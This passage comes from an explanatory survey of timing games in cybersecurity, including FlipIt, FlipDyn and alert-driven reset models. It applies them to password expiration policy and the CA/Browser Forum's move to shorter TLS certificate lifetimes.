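Pawlick and colleagues apply the model to two autonomous vehicles that should stay 8 units apart. A camera on the first vehicle and a range finder on the second give secure measurements. Compasses on both vehicles are hard to attack, so the vehicles always trust them. The two GPS signals come through cloud services that attackers can capture.

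The vehicles use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from noisy measurements. The filter predicts each measurement, and the gap between the predicted and actual values determines the risk level. In the simulations, a gap of more than 10 counts as high-risk. The vehicles ignore the measurements they don't trust and steer by the rest. The control cost is the sum of their squared deviations from the planned course and the steering effort, so lower is better.

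The table shows the average control cost over ten trials. In the first three rows, the attacker controls the second GPS service about 3 percent of the time. In the next two, new malware has made attacks much cheaper and raised this share to 10 percent.

| Attacker's messages | Vehicles' response | Average control cost |
|---|---|---|
| high-risk | trust everything | 191,463 |
| high-risk | reject high-risk messages | 42,531 |
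| low-risk | trust low-risk messages | 93,448 |
| low-risk, frequent attacks | trust low-risk messages | 923,300 |
| low-risk, frequent attacks | ignore the second GPS signal | 133,043 |
| low-risk, after the malware | sometimes trust the second GPS signal | 136,873 |

Rejecting high-risk messages lowers the cost by more than three quarters if the attacker doesn't adapt. A strategic attacker switches to smaller distortions that pass as low-risk, but these do less damage, so the filter still cuts the cost by about half. The vehicles are right to trust low-risk messages at this stage, and the outcome is a Gestalt equilibrium.

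Once the malware is in use, trusting low-risk messages nearly causes a collision in one simulated run. Pawlick and colleagues report that ignoring the signal some or all of the time lowers the average cost by a factor of at least six. Most of this difference comes from three of the ten trials, in which the cost of trusting the signal exceeded a million. The median cost shows a smaller but still clear improvement, by a factor of about 1.8. It falls from about 245,000 to 135,000 if the vehicles always ignore the signal, and to 138,000 if they sometimes trust it.

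Pawlick and colleagues recognize that always ignoring the signal can't be an equilibrium, because the attacker would leave and the vehicles would start trusting the signal again. They conclude that the vehicles should trust it with an intermediate probability, which would lower the attacker's share of control below 10 percent. In the conference presentation *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*, Pawlick (2018) calls the same outcome an unstable equilibrium and calls the repeated switching between trust and distrust the "Telemarketer Cycle".

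Under the model's assumptions, however, partial trust leaves the attacker's share at 10 percent. The vehicles can't be indifferent at that share either, since trusting the signal has an average cost of 923,300 and ignoring it only 133,043. They would therefore ignore the signal completely, and the cycle would start again.

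## When the defender learns something during play

A defender can fix all its resets in advance without loss only if it learns nothing useful during play. In van Dijk and colleagues' informal description of *FlipIt*, a light shows the defender whether a reset has just removed the attacker. Their standard analysis leaves out the light, and they return to it only in a list of possible extensions, where they call it "previous mover" feedback.

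For passwords, where a reset reveals nothing, van Dijk and colleagues suggest that a system could show users when someone last logged in to their account, which might reveal a thief. Users would have to take time to check this, so a model could let the defender find out who had control in return for a further deduction from the defender's payoff.

### What a reset could reveal

Return to the periodic equilibrium with a reset every 3 days at a cost of 1 and an attack every 4.5 days at a cost of 1.5, and give the defender the light. If it starts in control and resets on days 3, 6 and 9, the light flashes twice. The one reset without a flash narrows down the dates of the attacks:

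| Reset without a flash | First attack | Next attack after day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| day 9 | day 0 to 1.5 | day 9 to 10.5 |
| day 6 | day 1.5 to 3 | day 10.5 to 12 |
| day 3 | day 3 to 4.5 | day 12 to 13.5 |

The defender now knows the date of the next attack to within 1.5 days. If it resets halfway through this window, it sees a flash only if the attack came in the first half. If there is no flash, the attack will come in the second half, and another reset at the end of the window removes the attacker. Every attack halves the uncertainty, which falls to about two minutes after ten more attacks. From then on, the defender can reset right after each attack, which raises its benefit from 1/3 to almost 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78. The extra resets it needed while learning average out to zero over unlimited time.

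Under this strategy, the fourth reset comes on day 9.75, 11.25 or 12.75, depending on the flashes, so the defender can't schedule it before the game starts. The defender can still choose the rule in advance, but the rule has to contain conditions, as an attacker's rule does when the attacker can see resets.

The old equilibrium no longer holds either, because the attacker now pays 0.33 per day for almost no control and would do better to change the timing of its moves. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a related problem in practice, where a defender who has detected an advanced persistent threat tries to hide the detection so that the attacker doesn't change strategy.

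An attacker can avoid being tracked by striking at exponentially distributed intervals. The light then doesn't help a defender who knows the attack rate, just as seeing exponential resets doesn't help an attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues' theorem on exponential schedules provides an exception to the claim in their introduction that any amount of feedback benefits a player.

### Would an adaptive defender do better?

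Van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that if the attacker learns the date of the last reset whenever it moves, the defender can strictly increase its benefit by using feedback of its own. They say they have strong evidence but leave the conjecture to later work, and it still appears to be open. In 2019, *QFlip* described adaptive play as largely unexplored, and later studies of learning defenders have mostly used attackers with fixed schedules. The 2025 model by Jiao and colleagues is still periodic.

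The answer depends on details that the conjecture leaves open. For example, suppose an attack costs 1.5 and the defender commits to resetting at exponentially distributed intervals that average 100 days. The defender also threatens to switch permanently to a reset every 1.5 days on average if the light ever flashes, which would make further attacks unprofitable. The attacker can win about 100 days of control once, but this adds nothing to its average benefit over unlimited time, so it does no better by attacking than by staying away.

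If the attacker stays away, the defender's benefit is 0.99. Without feedback, a defender who draws its waiting times independently can't get more than 2/3 by keeping this attacker out. But the attacker is indifferent between staying away and taking the 100 days, and if it discounts the future even slightly, it will take them. The defender then has to carry out its threat and gets a benefit of 1/3. A proof of the conjecture would have to specify how an indifferent attacker behaves, and the proof's practical value would depend on the attacker's patience.

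### If both players know who has control

Several later models give the players more information than *FlipIt* does. *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) considers a physical system, such as a vehicle, that an attacker can take over and steer off course. At each time step, both players decide whether to attempt a takeover, which has a cost. As in *FlipIt*, simultaneous moves cancel out. The game lasts a fixed number of steps and is zero-sum, so the attacker's costs count as gains for the defender.

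A strategy in this model gives the probability of a takeover attempt for each time step, each state of the physical system and each player who might have control. Banik and Bopardikar find the equilibrium backwards, starting from the last step. Let Δ be the difference that control after the current step makes to the defender's total loss. If the defender has control, the equilibrium probabilities are

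- 1 − k_A/Δ that the defender makes a protective move
- k_D/Δ that the attacker tries to take over.

If the attacker has control, the defender tries to take it back with probability k_A/Δ, and the attacker protects its position with probability 1 − k_D/Δ.

As an example without the physics, suppose the game lasts three days and the defender loses 1 for each day that ends with the attacker in control. As in the one-shot reset game, a reset reduces the defender's payoff by 0.4 and an attack reduces the attacker's by 0.3. On the last day, Δ is 1. If the defender still has control, it resets with probability 0.7 and the attacker attacks with probability 0.4, as in the one-shot game.

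The defender's expected loss on the last day is 0.28 if it starts the day in control and 0.82 if the attacker does. If the attacker has control on day 2, the defender loses 1 more that day and an expected 0.82 − 0.28 = 0.54 more the next day, so Δ is 1.54. The same calculation gives a Δ of about 2.00 on day 1.

| Day | Reset, defender in control | Attack, defender in control | Reset, attacker in control | Protective move, attacker in control |
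|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 20% | 15% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 26% | 19% | 74% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 60% |

The defender resets less often when it knows that the attacker has control, which is the opposite of what a security team would do. In the game, simultaneous moves cancel out, and an attacker in control usually makes a protective move, so a reset at the same moment achieves nothing. This rule may be reasonable for two controllers competing for the same signal, but an attacker can hardly block a server reinstall just by acting at the same moment.

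The formulas apply only if Δ is larger than both costs. Banik and Bopardikar state that at least one player always has to randomize, but their proof assumes this condition. If a takeover gained the attacker only 0.25 and cost 0.3, neither player would move.

*FlipDyn* drops the assumption that an intrusion stays hidden, since an attack is secret only during the step in which it happens. Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan (2024) extend the model in *FlipDyn in Graphs* to a network in which the players move the contested position from node to node. They write that a feedback signal lets the players infer who has control, but their equilibrium strategies require the players to know the current node exactly. *Flip-Team* (2026) applies the same approach to a human and an autonomous agent who share control of a system and want to minimize the same cost. A human's attempt to take over may fail, but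 neither partner tries to hide anything.

### Estimating the danger from alerts

Most defenders know less than the players in *FlipDyn* but more than those in *FlipIt*. The survey *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that they often have noisy information from logs and intrusion detection systems. They can use it to update their beliefs about whether an attacker is inside.

Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, study a service that runs on several servers, so that it keeps working if a few of them fail. A controller on each server can't see whether its server is healthy or compromised. In each period, it goes through the same steps:

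1. It resets the server or waits.
2. An attacker may break in, with a fixed probability. The server may also crash.
3. The controller receives some number of alerts.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and returns to the first step.

For example, suppose an attacker breaks into a healthy server with probability 0.1 each day, and ignore crashes. A compromised server produces many alerts on 60 percent of days and a healthy one on 20 percent. The day after a reset, the probability of a compromise is 0.1 before the controller looks at the alerts. If there are many, it rises to

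(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06/0.24 = 0.25.

If there are few alerts, the defender's belief that the attacker has broken in falls to 0.04/0.76, or about 0.05. Overnight, an attacker who is not yet in has another 0.1 chance of breaking in, so a belief of 0.25 rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325 before the next day's alerts.

| Alerts on day 1 | Alerts on day 2 | Belief after day 1 | Belief after day 2 |
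|---|---|---|---|
| many | many | 25% | 59% |
| many | few | 25% | 19% |
| few | many | 5% | 34% |
| few | few | 5% | 8% |
| no alert system | no alert system | 10% | 19% |

Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategy is to reset whenever the belief reaches a certain threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent in the example, the controller resets after two consecutive days with many alerts, but not after a single one. Without an alert system, the belief after n days is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50 percent on day 7. The same rule then produces a reset every 7 days, so the defender is again following a schedule.

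The example also shows a danger of relying on alerts alone. If there are few alerts every day, the belief levels off at 11 percent and the controller never resets, so an attacker who knows how to avoid alerts could stay forever. A defender with alerts therefore still needs a schedule as a backup, and Hammar and Stadler's model includes one by setting a maximum time between resets.

Hammar and Stadler also built the system, called TOLERANCE, and attacked it with 10 types of network intrusion. They report that it was available more of the time and cost less to run than existing designs, many of which reset their servers periodically.

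### A strategic attacker who sees the alerts

The fixed break-in probability leaves out the attacker's decisions. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that develops the same system further, turns the problem into a game. In each period, the attacker can either try to break in or cause a false alarm that might provoke an unnecessary reset. The defender loses 1 for each reset and more than 1 for each period in which it leaves a compromised server running. The attacker tries to maximize the defender's total loss.

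The defender can no longer calculate its belief from the alerts alone, because the belief also depends on the attacker's strategy. If the defender expects an attack in only half of all periods, for example, the daily chance of a break-in falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the same alerts imply a lower probability of an intrusion. The attacker's best strategy in turn depends on when the defender will reset, so the belief and both players' strategies have to be in equilibrium.

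The thesis proves that this game always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The proof uses the chance that the server crashes, which has the same effect as discounting the future. The average cost in equilibrium is never more than 1 per period, because the defender could reset every period. The defender has a threshold best response to any fixed attacker strategy, but the equilibrium may require random choices. The thesis guarantees an equilibrium without random choices only if the defender can tell for certain whether the server is healthy.

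The attacker in this model sees the server's state, the defender's actions and all the alerts. This is a cautious assumption about what an intruder might know. It also simplifies the mathematics, because an attacker who sees all this can calculate the defender's belief, and both players can then base their decisions on the same number. Otherwise the attacker would have to estimate the defender's belief, the defender would have to estimate that estimate, and so on.

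*The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021) also relies on public observations to guarantee a Nash equilibrium, then studies a defender who commits to a strategy first. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) states that a related game, in which only the attacker sees the full state, has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. It treats each player's best response as a problem of when to stop, and the best time to stop again depends on the defender's belief.

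These equilibria can be hard to compute even when they are known to exist. In the thesis, an exact method for finding the defender's best response took 11 minutes when the defender had to reset at least every 5 periods, and more than 12 hours when the limit was 25. Without a limit, it had not finished after 10,000 minutes. Searching only for the best thresholds was much faster. Without a limit, three of the four search methods took 9 to 23 minutes to find strategies with an average cost of about 0.15 to 0.16 per period.

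The average costs with a limit are harder to interpret. For a limit of 5 periods, the thesis reports an average cost of 0.12, although a reset every 5 periods should cost at least 1/5 = 0.2 per period. The figure apparently leaves out the compulsory resets, so it doesn't show that a strict limit lowers the defender's costs.

The thesis also compares the equilibrium strategy with periodic resets. Using alerts always gives the defender a lower cost in these calculations, but the advantage shrinks as the alerts become less accurate. It also shrinks when the cost of an intrusion becomes extremely high, because the defender then resets constantly. Periodic resets can therefore be optimal if the alerts are poor or the cost of a reset is low.

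Someone who saw only the dates of the resets might not notice that the defender was using alerts. The thesis proves that if neither player's strategy changes over time, the intervals between resets look like those of a renewal schedule. But a defender who uses alerts tends to reset soon after an attack produces one, which a defender on a renewal schedule does not. Two defenders with the same distribution of intervals can therefore have very different shares of control.

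A recent model by Kouam and Rass, by contrast, gives the defender no alerts, and the game ends once the intruder reaches the critical machine. This makes sense if the defender would learn of the intrusion only when it was too late.

### Programs that learn when to move

To calculate a belief, the defender needs to know how often attacks succeed and how many alerts they cause. A learning program can instead improve its timing by trial and error. *QFlip*, which Oakley and Oprea introduced in 2019, was an early example. It plays the attacker in *FlipIt*, but the rules are the same for both players except for who starts in control.

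*QFlip* plays in discrete time steps, called ticks. Whenever it moves, it learns when the opponent last moved. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The two actions are moving and waiting. A situation is described by the time since the opponent's last known move, the time since *QFlip*'s own last move, or both.

Oakley and Oprea give *QFlip* a fixed positive reward for a move that takes control, a penalty equal to the move's cost for a move made when it already had control, and nothing for waiting. The positive reward is proportional to the opponent's average interval minus the cost of a move. The reward can't be the amount of control a move wins, because *QFlip* doesn't know how long it will keep control or exactly when it lost it.

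*QFlip* provably learns to move right after each move of a periodic opponent if it gives no weight to future rewards and a move costs it fewer ticks of control than the opponent waits between moves. In one experiment, the opponent moved every 50 ticks and a move cost *QFlip* the equivalent of 25 ticks of control. *QFlip* came close to the highest possible benefit, 0.48, after about 8,000 ticks when it tried few random moves and after about 64,000 when it tried many.

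Against periodic opponents, Oakley and Oprea report that *QFlip*'s average benefit was 5 to 50 percent higher than Greedy's, even though Greedy was given the distribution of the opponent's moves in advance. The difference arises because Greedy drops out after an unlucky first move. With the costs in the experiment above, Greedy should drop out half the time, so *QFlip*'s benefit should be about twice Greedy's. Against an opponent with uniformly distributed intervals, *QFlip* did 15 percent better than Greedy.

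*QFlip* took longer to learn to play against exponential opponents. If the opponent moves every 100 ticks on average, the best interval for *QFlip* is 53 ticks at a move cost of 10 and 389 at a move cost of 90. To learn the longer interval, it has to wait that long many times. *QFlip* played almost optimally at every move cost only in the longest runs, which lasted about 4.1 million ticks.

These numbers would be a problem for a defender in practice. If a tick is one hour, 8,000 ticks are 11 months, 64,000 are more than 7 years, and 4.1 million are more than 460 years. The attacker would also have to keep the same habits throughout. A real defender would need to learn from simulations or from many similar systems at once.

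Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, made the defender the learner and replaced the table with a neural network. The network takes the time since the defender's last move and the time since the attacker's last known move, and estimates the value of resetting or waiting. Each reset reduces the defender's payoff by the equivalent of 4 ticks of control. They report that the network learned the best response to periodic and exponential attackers. They also extended the game to more than two players.

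Their results aren't directly comparable with those of *QFlip*, because the defender wins if both players move at the same time. If the attacker moves every 50 ticks, the defender can therefore reset at the same moments and never lose control, for a benefit of 1 − 4/50 = 0.92. Under the original rules, a defender already in control also keeps it when both players move at once, but after a mistake it would first have to regain control.

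Both programs learned to beat opponents that never changed their strategy. An attacker who lost control right after every move would change strategy, so these results don't show what happens when both sides learn. They also don't settle the conjecture about adaptive defenders, which assumes an attacker who adapts.

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem. It models an attacker and a defender in a partially observed game that can change over time. Each player has a conjecture about how the game works, drawn from a set of possible models that may not include the true one. This is more realistic than assuming the defender knows the exact probability of every alert, but a player can choose the best action under its model and still be wrong about the danger.

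### People playing FlipIt

In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) also tested how well people learn an opponent's timing. They recruited 310 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds, for a total of 1,860 rounds. The opponent was a computer program that moved at regular intervals. The interval, between 1 and 5 seconds, and the time of the first move changed from round to round.

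Participants were told different amounts beforehand. Some were told only that their opponent might adapt to their moves, which was not true. Others were told that it moved periodically, and one group was also told its interval and the time of its first move, which was enough to calculate every later move. This information significantly affected the results. Participants improved over the rounds, though older ones improved less.

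*The Positive Impact of Task Familiarity, Risk Propensity, and Need For Cognition* (Reitter and Grossklags, 2019) combined these data with a second study of 151 people. Excluding five repeat participants left 456 people and 2,736 rounds. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) had already described two online experiments on the timing of security decisions.

In both studies, players learned after each move whether it had been wasted and, if not, how long the opponent had been in control. In the first study, they also saw a timeline with all moves up to their latest one. In the second, they saw only the result of their latest move and had to remember earlier results. Each move reduced a player's payoff by the same amount as one second of lost control.

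If the opponent moves every 3 seconds in a long game, a player with this feedback can follow each move immediately, for a benefit of almost 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Without the feedback, the best periodic schedule is to move every 2.4 seconds, for a benefit of only 0.18.

Reitter and Grossklags measured how far each move was from the opponent's nearest move, as a share of the opponent's interval. The ideal value is just above 0, and 0.5 means halfway between two of the opponent's moves. Among players who at least broke even, moves were most common shortly after the opponent's move, close to the optimum. Among players who lost money, moves were most common shortly before the opponent's move, which is the worst time because the player pays for the move and loses control almost immediately.

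The analysis of timing focused on 230 players who did better than the computer, about half the total. Their good timing is partly a product of this selection, since good timing made them successful. The moves of the less successful players are more informative, because they suggest that many had roughly learned the rhythm but acted slightly too early.

Among people with an average willingness to take risks, those who enjoyed thinking hard generally did better, especially when they could see the timeline. People who were more willing to take risks improved more with practice.

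The experiments test whether people can use feedback against an opponent who never adapts. A defender who cannot see intrusions must instead choose a reset rate without finding out whether earlier resets were necessary. Reitter and Grossklags left for future work an experiment in which players learn how well they did only after the game has ended.

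## Password and certificate renewal rules

Organizations set renewal dates for passwords and web certificates in advance, partly because they may not notice a theft. In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers decided that certificates must expire much sooner, but three months later the US government's standards agency banned routine password changes.

### Random password resets

*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) applies *FlipIt* to the common rule that users must change their password every 90 days. A thief notices each change and probably knows the interval, because organizations usually set the same one for everyone. Regular changes therefore leave the account almost unprotected, and Bowers and colleagues recommend changing passwords at random intervals instead.

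The example is a company e-mail account worth $2 per day to both sides. A reset costs $17, the average cost of a help-desk call about a password at a large beverage company. Stolen e-mail passwords sold for $4 to $30 at the time, according to the security company Symantec. Measured in days of control, the defender's cost k_D is 8.5 and the attacker's cost k_A is between 2 and 15. If the password is changed every 90 days, the defender's benefit is −$0.19 per day. The table shows the best exponential schedules.

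| Price of a stolen password | Resets, on average | Attacks | Defender's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | every 289 days | every 35 days | $0.06 |
| $8 | every 145 days | every 37 days | $0.12 |
| $20 | every 10 days | none | $0.30 |
| $30 | every 15 days | none | $0.87 |

If a password costs the thief just under $20, the defender does best to tolerate the thief and reset the password about every two months. At $20, the defender does best to reset it every 10 days, which keeps the thief out. At $4, the thief has the account 94 percent of the time even under the best schedule. The model therefore gives little support to routine changes when passwords are cheap to steal.

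Bowers and colleagues stress that their figures are illustrative. They get the $2 per day by assuming the account is worth about ten times what the 90-day rule costs, so the example can't show whether that rule is too expensive.

The recommendation for cryptographic keys is regular replacement. In the example given, a company has 10,000 keys, and replacing one costs $1. A thief spends $10,000 to copy them all and then earns $4 per key per year, so the attack pays for itself after three months. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than that, even a thief who sees every replacement gives up. This costs $4 per key per year, while a stolen key would cost the company $200 per year. If the thief can't see the replacements, replacing the keys every six months is enough.

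### What an old password reveals about the next one

This advice assumes that a reset always removes the attacker. But unlike a randomly generated key, a new password that a person chooses often resembles the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how often an attacker who knows an old password can work out a later one. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required users to change their passwords every three months.

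Zhang and colleagues cracked as many passwords as they could, then studied the 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the user later replaced. Their program started from an old password and tried small changes, such as raising a digit by one or moving a block of characters. They used four fifths of the accounts to find the best order for these changes, then ran the attack on the remaining fifth.

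The program found the later password in 41 percent of accounts in an offline attack, where the attacker can test guesses on its own computer, for example against encrypted files. It took less than three seconds on average for each password it found. In an online attack, where a website may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, the program found the later password in 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. A strict limit of five guesses would have reduced this to 13 percent. Users who had made such a small change before tended to do so again, and among them the rates rose to 63 percent offline and 39 percent online.

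The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords Zhang and colleagues couldn't crack, so the rates may be too high for users in general. But even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would have succeeded offline on about 31 percent of all accounts. The rates may also be too low for a single reset, because Zhang and colleagues picked the old and the later password at random from each account's history, and the user may have changed the password several times in between.

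### When a reset may fail

The periodic example with a reset every 3 days and an attack every 4.5 days shows what such failures cost the defender. Suppose that each reset fails with probability q, independently of the others, and that an attacker who survives a reset keeps control without paying for a new attack. At a randomly chosen moment, the attacker has control if every reset since the last attack has failed. The last attack is equally likely to have happened at any time in the past 4.5 days, so the number of resets since then is

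- 0 with probability 1/3, which is the attacker's share of control if resets always work
- 2 with probability 1/12, because the last attack was more than 3 days ago in a third of cases, and a second reset has followed in a quarter of those
- 1 with the remaining probability, 7/12.

The attacker's share is therefore 1/3 + 7q/12 + q²/12. With a reset cost of 1, the defender's benefit falls from 1/3 to

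1/3 − 7q/12 − q²/12.

Failed resets also make it harder to deter an attacker who knows only the reset rate. On average, an attack at a random moment wins half an interval, as before, plus q/(1 − q) intervals because of failed resets. At an attack cost of 1.5, the defender has to reset more often than once every 3 × (1 − q)/(1 + q) days to deter this attacker. The table uses the two failure rates from the password study.

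| Resets that fail | Attacker's share of control | Defender's benefit | Longest interval that deters | Defender's benefit with deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 0.33 | 3 days | almost 0.67 |
| 17% | 43% | 0.23 | 2.1 days | almost 0.53 |
| 41% | 59% | 0.08 | 1.3 days | almost 0.20 |

In reality, the failures are concentrated among certain users. If the same 41 percent of users always chose a predictable password, the attacker's average share would be 61 percent, only slightly more than in the table. But resetting those users' passwords would achieve nothing, and even the fastest schedule would not deter attacks on them.

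With exponential resets, independent failures have the same effect as a higher reset cost. Successful resets still occur at random with a constant average rate, but if each reset fails with probability q, the defender pays for an average of 1/(1 − q) resets to get one that works. In the e-mail example, a failure rate of 17 percent raises the effective cost of a reset from $17 to about $20.50, and deterrence becomes the better option at a password price of $24 instead of $20. At a failure rate of 41 percent, the threshold is about $34, which is above Symantec's price range.

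### Changing a password only on evidence

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) forbids US federal agencies from making users change their passwords periodically, but requires them to force a change if there is evidence of a compromise. It is revision 4 of SP 800-63B, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that other organizations may adopt voluntarily. The previous revision only advised against periodic changes.

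NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), which covers the previous revision, gives the reasons. Users often respond to a forced change with a small modification that attackers can imitate, so the change creates a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues measured this problem. Users also choose weaker passwords if they expect to replace them soon. Zhang and colleagues mention this claim but couldn't test it because they had no comparable passwords from a system without forced changes.

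If the claim is right, it undermines another assumption of *FlipIt*, that the cost of an attack doesn't depend on how often the defender resets. In the e-mail example, random resets every 15 days on average deter a thief who has to pay $30 for a password. But if users respond to these frequent changes by choosing passwords that cost only $15 to steal, the defender has to reset every 7.5 days on average to deter the thief. At $17 per reset, this costs more than the account is worth.

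NIST instead aims to make passwords harder to obtain. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 15 characters if the password is the only protection, a check against a list of common and previously exposed passwords, and a limit on failed logins. In the model, these measures raise k_A without raising f_D.

A rule based on evidence can work better than any schedule if the evidence comes quickly. Suppose the company discovers a theft after 10 days on average and then forces a change that always works. Stealing the password costs the thief $30, as much as 15 days of control are worth, so the theft is no longer worthwhile. The thief stays away and the company never has to pay for a reset, so it keeps the full $2 per day instead of $0.87. It doesn't need a binding promise, because it will want to replace any password it knows has been stolen.

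But a $4 password would still be worth stealing, and a thief who quietly reads e-mail may leave no evidence. Hammar and Stadler's model with alerts includes a maximum time between resets for such cases, but NIST allows no such limit for passwords. NIST's position is easier to defend if scheduled changes often fail and make passwords weaker than if they work as *FlipIt* assumes. NIST's answers also limit the guidance to human users, so the guidance doesn't contradict the advice of Bowers and colleagues to replace cryptographic keys regularly.

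### Certificates that expire sooner

A web certificate links a site's name to a public key, and the site proves its identity with the matching private key. A thief who copies the private key and can intercept a visitor's connection can impersonate the site. This works until the certificate expires or the visitor's browser detects that the issuer has revoked it.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, agreed in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates from 398 days to 47. Of the 30 issuers that took part, 25 voted in favor and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favor. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the dates of the three stages in which the limit falls. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each certificate runs for the maximum lifetime and has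 a new key.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left if a thief copies the key at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| from March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| from March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| from March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The 200-day limit is now in force. DigiCert, a certificate issuer, stays one day below each maximum, so it currently issues 199-day certificates and will switch to 99-day certificates on March 1, 2027.

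Every certificate shows its expiry date, so the renewal schedule has none of the randomness that Bowers and colleagues recommend for passwords. A thief who can choose when to steal a key can therefore use it for almost the certificate's full lifetime. This matters less if the key leaks by accident or in an untargeted attack, because the timing is then unrelated to the expiry date.

The schedule is also binding, unlike most announced schedules in the models. Browsers reject expired certificates, so a site can't quietly skip a renewal once it believes attackers have lost interest.

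### Which reasons concern hidden theft

The CA/Browser Forum gives six reasons for shorter certificate lifetimes, but only some of them resemble the argument for resetting a system that may have a hidden intruder.

| Reason | Does it match the hidden-intrusion argument? |
|---|---|
| Information in a certificate becomes outdated | No. The owner usually knows what has changed. |
| Someone else may be able to use a certificate that is no longer correct | Partly. This includes unnoticed key theft, but also former owners of a domain. |
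| Issuers sometimes make mistakes | Partly. A mistake may go unnoticed, but nobody has to break in. |
| Browsers can't rely on revocation | Partly. Revocation only starts after someone has discovered a problem. |
| Sites can replace weak cryptography faster | No. |
| Site owners will automate renewals | No. Automation makes resets cheaper but doesn't explain why they are necessary. |

The forum's second reason, that an early expiry date limits the damage even if nobody takes any further action, most closely fits the needs of a defender who can't see intrusions. The argument about revocation instead concerns thefts that the owner may already know about. Owners and issuers don't always act on that knowledge, and the information doesn't always reach browsers in time.

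*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023), which the forum cites, estimates that cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 to 90 days would reduce risky access to valid keys by 75 percent. Most of this access doesn't come from known thefts. A summary on the Internet Society's website attributes 493 affected certificates per day to compromised keys, 2,593 to new domain owners and 9,495 to changes in managed certificate services. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods, and the number of compromised keys excludes thefts that nobody has discovered.

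### Renewals that keep the old key

Renewing a certificate doesn't lock out somewho has stolen the site's private key if the new certificate uses the same key. In the model, such a renewal is a reset that always fails. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) traced 42,690 private keys, accidentally published on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Docker Hub, to 139,767 certificates. The certificates outnumber the keys partly because many organizations reuse a key when they renew. One key appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years.

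The forum's decision limits the lifetime of certificates but not of keys, so shorter certificate lifetimes protect against hidden key theft only if sites also generate a new key at each renewal. Even then, an intruder who still has access to the server can copy the new key.

Ferry and colleagues also found that public evidence often doesn't lead to a reset. In September 2025, 2,622 of the leaked keys still had a valid certificate, and issuers had revoked only 80 certificates. About a fifth of the keys from GitHub had been public for two years or more. The researchers sent the owners more than 4,300 warning e-mails and had received 54 answers by October. A rule like NIST's, which requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise, would do little for owners who don't notice or understand that evidence. An expiry date at least forces them to act, though not necessarily to replace the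 key.

### What automation changes

A site that uses the full lifetime of each certificate will need about eight renewals a year under the 47-day limit, up from about one under the old limit. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, writes for DigiCert that this makes automation essential. Once software requests and installs certificates, k_D falls because each renewal needs almost no human work. The one-time setup of the software isn't part of k_D.

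A simple calculation shows how far k_D would have to fall to justify the new limit by itself. Suppose keys leak at a low constant rate μ per day, whatever the owner does, and the owner loses 1 for each day that someone else can use a valid key. If the owner replaces certificate and key every l days, a leaked key stays useful for l/2 days on average. The loss per day is about

μl/2 + k_D/l,

which is lowest at l = √(2k_D/μ). The best interval therefore depends on the square root of the cost. If 398 days was the best interval before, 47 days is best only if a renewal becomes about 72 times cheaper. Software that replaces an hour of work with 50 seconds would achieve this.

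Against a targeted attacker, cheaper renewals don't change the interval that deters, but they make deterrence affordable for more defenders.

In the models, the defender knows its costs and then chooses a rate. The forum instead sets a minimum rate and expects owners to lower their costs in response. Some may be unable to. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes a warning from TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, that sites without automation might give up encrypted connections altogether. For the owners of these sites, k_D would stay so high that they would rather stop using certificates than renew them at the required rate.

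### What the rules can and cannot test

These cases can show whether a model's assumptions hold, such as whether a reset removes a thief or whether the attacker can see the reset. Determining whether defenders and attackers have reached the equilibrium rates isn't possible from these cases, because it would require data on what attacks cost, what control is worth to each side and how often attackers strike, including attacks that nobody notices.

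The limits are not estimates of these rates either. A bank and a hobby site have very different values of k_A and k_D, so their equilibrium intervals should differ, but the same 47-day maximum will apply to both. Google had promoted a 90-day limit before Apple proposed 47 days, and then voted for Apple's plan. Many organizations may also renew at the maximum interval simply because the rule allows it.

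Researchers will be able to compare the number of known key thefts before and after the limits shorten in 2027 and 2029. But a drop could mean that attackers have given up, or that more certificates expire before anyone discovers the theft.
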